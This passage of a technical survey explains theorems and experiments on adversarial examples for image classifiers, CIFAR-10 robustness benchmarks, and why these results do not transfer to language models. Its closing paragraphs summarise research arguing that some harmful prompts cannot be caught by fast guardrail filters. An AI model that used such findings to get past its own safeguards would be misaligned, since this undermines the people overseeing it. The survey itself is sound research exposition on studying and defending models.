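The filters are the same at every position, so rotating the input's values in the same way everywhere is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights. Random weights are equally likely in every rotation, so the proof can hold the network fixed and rotate the input at random. If the network outputs "positive" on a fair share of the rotated inputs and "negative" on a fair share, isoperimetry implies that almost every rotated input is close to rotated inputs with each output.

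For activation functions that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as the hyperbolic tangent, negating the input negates the output. The network therefore gives each answer on half of the rotated inputs, regardless of its depth or the weights of its later layers. For a fully connected network with D = 3,072, the theorem gives a perturbation of at most 20% of the input's length that flips the answer of at least 95% of random networks.

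The guarantee for convolutional networks is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the number of values at each position, not the total number in the image. A colour photograph has three values at each position, and for three the formula gives perturbations longer than the image itself. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one provides no method for finding the perturbation.

Training could remove this fragility, since trained weights are not random. Daniely and Schacham tested networks with 2 to 8 layers that they had trained to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled each image to length 28, which makes the theorem's step, 1/√D of that length, equal to 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. Trained networks can therefore be fragile on a similar scale, but a proof about them has to account for how training changes the weights.

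### Why small weights can be fragile

Networks usually train on a loss that approaches zero without reaching it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by increasing its weights. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction settles. Lyu and Li and, separately, Ji and Telgarsky worked out which directions are possible for gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For two-layer ReLU networks, the direction is a stationary point of the following problem: find the smallest weights for which

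y · f(x) ≥ 1

on every training example, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the network's output. (A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.) This preference for small weights is an implicit bias, because nobody wrote it into the loss.

For a linear classifier, the preference for small weights helps, because the smallest weights that satisfy these conditions give the widest margin and so the best ℓ2 robustness on the training set. With two layers, the same preference can reduce robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the problem with perpendicular training points, and a version with 16 small clusters shows how it arises.

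Let D = 10,000, and let the cluster centres be perpendicular vectors of length 100. Eight clusters have label +1 and eight have label −1, and each cluster is practically a single point. Any two centres are 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations longer than 70.7 at every centre. The table compares three networks that output the correct label, +1 or −1, at every centre.

| Network | Smallest possible sum of squared weights and biases | Shortest perturbation that flips the label of a centre |
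|---|---|---|
| One neuron per cluster, with biases | 32 | 70.7 |
| One neuron per cluster, no biases | 0.32 | 33.3 |
| One neuron per label, no biases | 0.11 | 25 |

With biases, each neuron's weights point towards its own centre, and a negative bias keeps the neuron off unless the input lies more than halfway to that centre. At any centre, one neuron is on and the other 15 are far below their thresholds. To flip the label, an adversary has to turn that neuron off and another one on, which takes the largest perturbation any classifier could require.

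Without biases, the network can give the same outputs at the centres with weights half as large, and the sum of squares falls by a factor of 100. But at each centre, the other 15 neurons are now exactly at the point of switching on. Starting from a positive centre, the adversary can move slightly towards all eight negative centres at once. Because the centres are perpendicular, moving a distance a towards each one takes a total length of only √8 · a but has eight times the effect of moving a towards just one.

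With one neuron per label, the weights are smaller still. The positive neuron responds to all eight positive centres, so the adversary can also lower its output by moving away from all of them. The shortest perturbation that changes the label has length 100/√16 = 25, the same as for a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from all the clusters.

With k clusters, this last distance is √(D/k), so it shrinks as clusters are added, even though the distance between the centres stays the same. With 1,600 clusters, a perturbation of 2.5 is enough, while the robust network withstands perturbations of up to 70.7 for any number of clusters.

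### From the example to a theorem

Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point has this weakness. The first-order conditions make each neuron's weights a weighted sum of training examples. Neurons that raise the output add positive examples and subtract negative ones, and neurons that lower it do the reverse. Let z be a perturbation that points away from all the positive examples and towards all the negative ones. Starting from a positive example:

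1. Moving along z never increases the input to a neuron that raises the output.
2. A short first stretch brings every neuron that lowers the output to at least the point of switching on.
3. From then on, these neurons all respond. Their combined response is large, because otherwise the network could not output −1 on the negative examples.

For the 16 centres, the constants in this proof give a perturbation of length about 50 that flips the label in every network that gradient flow can converge to, whatever the network's width or starting point. The same perturbation works for every positive example, and its reverse works for every negative one. It depends only on the data, so it also transfers from one trained network to another. Experiments on real networks have also found perturbations that work across many examples and transfer between networks.

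This theorem covers only attacks on the training examples, and it allows only a few examples, about eight for random points with D = 3,072. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data in k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √D. Each cluster is Gaussian, with standard deviation at most 1 in every direction, and a fixed share of the clusters has each label. The network is trained on at least k(ln D)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

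Under these conditions, gradient flow that reaches a low training loss converges to a network with almost no standard error, even if the network has far more weights than there are training examples. Yet a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(D/k) changes the network's prediction on nearly every new input. A network with one neuron per cluster can withstand perturbations of length √D/8. Gradient flow misses this robust solution at every width, so a network as large as the law of robustness requires is not guaranteed to be robust.

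The proof shows that the trained network, despite its nonlinear neurons, remains sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, as a linear classifier would be. Frei and colleagues compared the network with a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. If the clusters are tight, that rule has almost no standard error and withstands perturbations of size proportional to √D, so a simple method can learn a robust classifier from the same data.

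Vardi and colleagues also tested larger training sets than their theorem covers. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons on up to D^1.5 random points with random labels, for D between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √D flipped the network's predictions on all of these points. In a separate test with n = D, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

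The largest of these experiments are weaker evidence that training missed a robust solution. The known robust network needs one neuron per training point, or about 31,600 neurons for D = 1,000. The law of robustness also suggests that a network with a million weights may be too small to fit that many random labels smoothly.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Training can also leave a network fragile by failing to change some of its weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, studies data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space. The first layer starts with random weights of variance 1/D and is the only layer trained.

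Each training step changes a neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value. If the subspace is small compared with the whole space and half of the neurons are on, the perpendicular part of the output's gradient with respect to the input has length about 0.7. A perturbation of length about 1.4 perpendicular to the subspace is then enough to cancel an output of 1. For comparison, an input of length √D has length about 55 when D = 3,072.

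Data in a subspace have no volume, so they are extremely localized. A classifier that ignored the directions perpendicular to the subspace would be immune to attacks along those directions. Smaller initial weights would reduce this vulnerability, as would weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

### Realistic images with a known best classifier

For real photographs, nobody knows the classifier with the lowest standard error, so it is hard to tell whether a network is fragile because of the data or because of training. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built image datasets for which this optimal classifier can be computed exactly. They fitted a separate probability model to each class of real images and drew new images from the models. Given two classes, the optimal classifier picks the one whose model makes the image more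 likely.

Each model is a mixture of many Gaussian distributions. Each Gaussian varies widely in a few directions (10 for faces and 6 for digits) and has only a little noise in the rest. These models provide 12 tasks with faces, such as telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and 3 with handwritten digits. The images are somewhat blurry but recognizable, and the optimal classifier is nearly always right.

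Whether it is also robust depends on the symmetry of the classes:

- **Equal noise:** Suppose that all the Gaussians have the same small amount of noise and the same spread in their main directions, and that those within a class are well separated. As the noise shrinks, the optimal classifier withstands almost any perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between the flat surfaces on which the two classes lie.
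- **Unequal noise:** Suppose that one class hardly varies in some direction in which the other varies a lot. A small step in that direction takes an image of the narrow class to a place where the wide class is more likely.

As an example of the second effect, suppose the two classes are identical except in one direction, where they have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The narrow class is more likely only within 0.03 of the mean, so a perturbation just over 0.03 is enough to change the optimal answer for any input labelled as the narrow class. Neither effect depends on the dimension.

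When Richardson and Weiss made a dataset in which all the Gaussians had equal noise, the average perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier on male and female faces was 3.3, which visibly changed the picture. After they added one very noisy Gaussian to each class, the average fell to 0.9, which was almost invisible.

They then trained a convolutional network and support vector machines on the symmetric datasets, where the optimal classifier is robust. Support vector machines look for a boundary with a wide margin. The linear version draws a flat boundary, while the version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares an image with training images, giving nearby ones the most influence. The table gives the results for smiling faces.

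| Classifier | Average ℓ2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 3.14 |
| RBF kernel machine | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

On all 15 tasks, the convolutional network was accurate but easy to fool. Adding filters or layers, or training on up to a million images, did not noticeably improve its robustness. The RBF machine learned a robust classifier from the same images, so neither the data nor the size of the training set made the network's fragility unavoidable. This resembles the result of the cluster theorem, in which a rule based on nearby examples is robust but a network is not.

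Richardson and Weiss used TRADES, an adversarial training method with a parameter that controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The only value that produced a robust network also made it much less accurate than the RBF machine.

A stronger attack might find shorter perturbations, especially for the RBF machine. Its output can be nearly flat far from the training images, so the gradient gives an attack little information about which direction to move. For the optimal classifier, the theorem supports the measurements, but it holds only in the limit of small noise.

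The ranking was the same on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Without an attack, however, the RBF machine was on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Real classes may also have unequal noise, in which case the most accurate classifier need not be robust. The real images therefore separate the effect of training from that of the data less cleanly than the artificial ones do.

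### How these assumptions differ from current practice

The proofs for trained networks cover networks with two layers, while modern image classifiers have dozens. When Daniely reviewed earlier work in 2025, the results he cited for trained networks were still limited to two layers. His own extension covers deeper convolutional networks, but only with random weights.

Photographs also do not form nearly perpendicular clusters. Pixel values are never negative, so two images can be exactly perpendicular only if, for each colour value, at least one of the two has a zero. Subtracting the average image helps, but for D = 3,072 and perpendicular centres of length 55, the theorem of Frei and colleagues allows at most nine clusters, even if the typical point is only 1 away from its centre. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the theorem does not cover even two clusters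 unless D is at least about 1.4 million. Frei and colleagues conjectured that the result holds for many more clusters, including in data that no flat boundary can separate.

The theorems describe the limit that training approaches if it continues forever. Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate steadily and train until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ to get close to that limit. Most practical training stops much earlier and often includes weight decay or random changes to the images, which alter the problem that the weights solve.

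Adversarial training changes that problem by requiring the network to be right on perturbed examples too. In the 16-cluster example with ε = 40, both networks without biases fail on perturbed training points, so neither fits the new training set, but the robust network does. If adversarial training reaches a low loss against every allowed perturbation, the network is robust on the training examples by definition. The implicit-bias theorems therefore explain why ordinary training can produce fragile networks, but not why adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks on their training images and fail against attacks on new images.

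## The checks applied to CIFAR-10 and to language models

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 networks label about 75% of test images correctly under attack. None of the impossibility theorems explains why their accuracy is not higher.

### The best networks measured

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. An ordinarily trained network scores 0%, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores 44%. In April 2026, the top entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). It correctly labelled 93.68% of test images without an attack and 73.71% under attack.

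This network is a 94-layer WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, and its layer sizes imply about 366 million parameters. It processed 500 million training images, mostly from a pool of 300 million generated ones. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for training compute.

Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% without an attack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their network, a transformer with 302 million parameters, also processed about 500 million images, but used only 50 million distinct generated ones. At the speed they reported, training would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. The network was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

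Some higher AutoAttack scores have fallen under other attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard, ranks a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy, but a stronger attack reduces this to 73.10%. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists a defense that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification. Its accuracy was 79.1% under AutoAttack but only 48.8% under another attack.

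### The theoretical limits

In the table, a limit "binds" if it explains why networks stop near 75%. It is "silent" if its assumptions allow a calculation but the result rules out nothing of interest. It "does not apply" if photographs or current networks fall outside its assumptions.

| Result | What it gives for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | Estimated minimum robust error of 6.3% for a 5% standard error | Silent |
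| Concentration with uncertain labels | Estimated limit of 82% robust accuracy, for standard errors of at least 8%; the best network's is about 4% | Does not apply |
| Cube theorem | A negative lower bound on vulnerability, even for evenly spread classes | Silent |
| Smooth generators | A limit for ℓ2 attacks, which can be stronger than ℓ∞ attacks at this radius | Does not apply |
| Overlap between classes | A floor of zero for cats and horses in the training images | Silent |
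| Accuracy–robustness trade-off (Tsipras and colleagues) | A limit for an artificial distribution with many weak signals | Does not apply |
| Gaussian sample gap (√D) | No gap for a task that already needs thousands of examples | Does not apply |
| Bagging theorems of 2026 | A guarantee on robust error that exceeds 100% for any class with VC dimension above 833 | Silent |
| Exponential sample sizes | Limits for random bit strings and Gaussian inputs near the true boundary | Does not apply |
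| Computational hardness | Limits for data built around a secret | Does not apply |
| Law of robustness | About 154 million parameters to fit 50,000 noisy labels smoothly, ignoring constants | Silent |
| Random weights and implicit bias | Limits for untrained networks and for two-layer networks trained without an adversary | Does not apply |

None of the limits is binding. The law of robustness restricts only networks that fit label noise. For those networks, counting the generated images in n would raise the requirement to 154 billion parameters (50 million images times 3,072 values each).

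Bunzel found that the leaderboard's robust CIFAR-10 networks at this radius scored 7.6 points lower on unperturbed images, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. This is evidence that current methods of robust training reduce standard accuracy, but no theorem shows that the loss is unavoidable for photographs.

### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the test loss with the formula

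L = A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The loss combines performance with and without an attack. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large both become.

B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their best generator scored 1.65. At a distance of zero, two versions of the fit give E values of 0.48 and 0.52, which correspond to an accuracy limit of about 90%.

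The curve approaches this limit very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network. Part of the computation goes to generating attacks during training, which makes each step require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

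The fit made useful predictions for settings closer to the data. It implied that Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

The plateau is much less certain, because it is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks, and a different design or training method could give a different E.

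### When an attack changes what people see

To find out what might cause a plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people were right about roughly 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

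Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. Some showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

Such images limit the score of even a classifier that always agrees with people. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that everyone now sees a deer, the correct label in the benchmark is still "horse", because the benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition. A classifier that answers "deer" loses a point, although its answer is correct under the error-region definition. If attacks can do this to 7.3% of test images, a classifier that always agrees with people can score at most 92.7%.

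Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for part of the network's errors, but most of the attacked images it misclassified still showed their original class.

This ceiling does not cover every possible classifier. The distances between training images may allow a perfect robust score, but the further a classifier scored above the ceiling, the more it would have to disagree with people, for example by answering "horse" for pictures that they see as deer.

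The height of the ceiling is uncertain, partly because the test had only three participants. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so about a third of their shortfall would probably have occurred without an attack. But the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small perturbations can strongly change which category people see if they are designed with robust networks rather than ordinary ones.

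Perturbations of 8/255 are often visible even when they leave the class unchanged. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers detected them more than 80% of the time.

### Evidence since 2024

A transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues beat the 2024 record by about one point, using fewer distinct images of slightly lower quality. Its score is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau, so it hardly tests the prediction. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's July 2026 survey was published after 2024. This could mean that progress has become harder or that researchers have moved to other problems.

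*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two more examples of attacks that changed what people saw. Both perturbations stayed within 8/255. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain, as the network did. These are only two selected images, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

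Robust networks still differ from people in other ways. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be close to half, because each choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair.

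A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers is more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This shows that a robust classifier can make mistakes that people would not. The experiment does not measure how many attacked CIFAR-10 images are invalid, because its images were not slightly altered photographs.

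Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a large difference between networks and photographs. They collected inputs that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence, then measured how many directions those inputs varied in. The measure is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals D if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance lies in one.

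The measured number of directions was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The gap between the networks and the photographs suggests that networks assign to a class many inputs that look nothing like photographs of it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, but this correlation does not prove that reducing the number would make a network robust.

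### What the theorems need from a language model

A language model takes a text prompt and returns more text. To apply the theorems about image classifiers to it, someone would first have to define a distance between prompts, a true label for each output and a distribution over inputs.

One can measure the distance between two prompts by counting the tokens (words or word pieces) that differ, but a small distance does not guarantee a similar meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a request, and two prompts with the same meaning may have no words in common. A radius therefore cannot separate changes that should leave the answer unchanged from those that should alter it.

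Users can also write any prompt they like, so the perturbation radius is effectively unlimited, and the expansion of any nonempty error region contains every prompt. Robust error is therefore 100% if the model handles even one prompt badly and 0% otherwise, regardless of concentration of measure.

True labels exist for narrow tasks such as spam detection. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to reduce an attack's success rate against spam classifiers to 10% or less. That computation grew roughly as p^0.60, where p is the number of parameters. As a share of the original training computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Adversarial training with a weaker attack did not reach the target at any model size.

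Open-ended requests have no single correct answer. A developer can replace the true label with a judgment of whether an answer is acceptable, but that judgment depends on the developer's policy, and reasonable people may disagree about particular answers.

Companies can sample from the distribution of prompts by recording what users write, but nobody has a formula for this distribution or knows its concentration function. The distribution also changes as people find new uses for a model.

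Talagrand's theorem does not apply to real text, because the tokens depend heavily on one another. If a prompt had 1,000 independent tokens and the model handled 1% of prompts badly, the theorem would imply that changing at most 96 tokens is enough to turn 99% of prompts into ones the model handles badly. With a million tokens, about 3,000 changes would be enough, or 0.3% of the prompt. Even if the theorem did apply, changing 96 tokens out of 1,000 could turn the prompt into a different request.

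The table shows where each kind of proof fails for a chatbot that answers open-ended requests.

| Result | What the proof uses | What is missing for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | The probability of an error region's expansion | True labels to define the region, and a known concentration function |
| Sphere and cube theorems | An isoperimetric inequality and a limit on each class's density | A known inequality of this kind for natural text |
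| Smooth generators | Small changes in random numbers that cause small changes in the input | Smoothness, since text changes by whole tokens and one change can affect all later ones |
| Overlap between classes | Pairs of inputs with different labels that an adversary can make identical | Agreed labels and a defined set of allowed changes |
| Gaussian sample gap | Gaussian noise around two class centres | Inputs with numerical values and two classes |
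| Bagging theorems | Two labels and a known set of allowed changes | Two labels, and a set of changes that preserve the right answer |
| Computational hardness | A lasting signal that only a secret makes easy to read | Evidence that real prompts contain such a signal |
| Law of robustness | Isoperimetry and a limit on how fast the output changes with the input | A suitable distance and evidence of isoperimetry |
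| Implicit bias | Small continuous changes to the input of a two-layer network | Continuous inputs and a two-layer model |

Some results can be used on narrower tasks. The bagging theorems cover a filter that labels messages as spam or not spam, provided that the learner knows which changes to expect. A researcher could also list the changes an adversary may make and then compute an overlap floor for a labelled collection of messages. Neither the theorems nor this calculation requires a norm.

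Two papers derive limits on guardrails, the filters and rules that developers use to block harmful requests or answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) assumed that guardrails work by checking proofs and used an incompleteness argument to conclude that no fixed set of guardrails can block every forbidden prompt. However, the unprovable statement in that argument is about program length, not harm.

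Neither paper's argument uses a distance between prompts, and both assume some standard of what is harmful or forbidden. Their claims about filtering are therefore separate from the theorems about small perturbations, not extensions of them.
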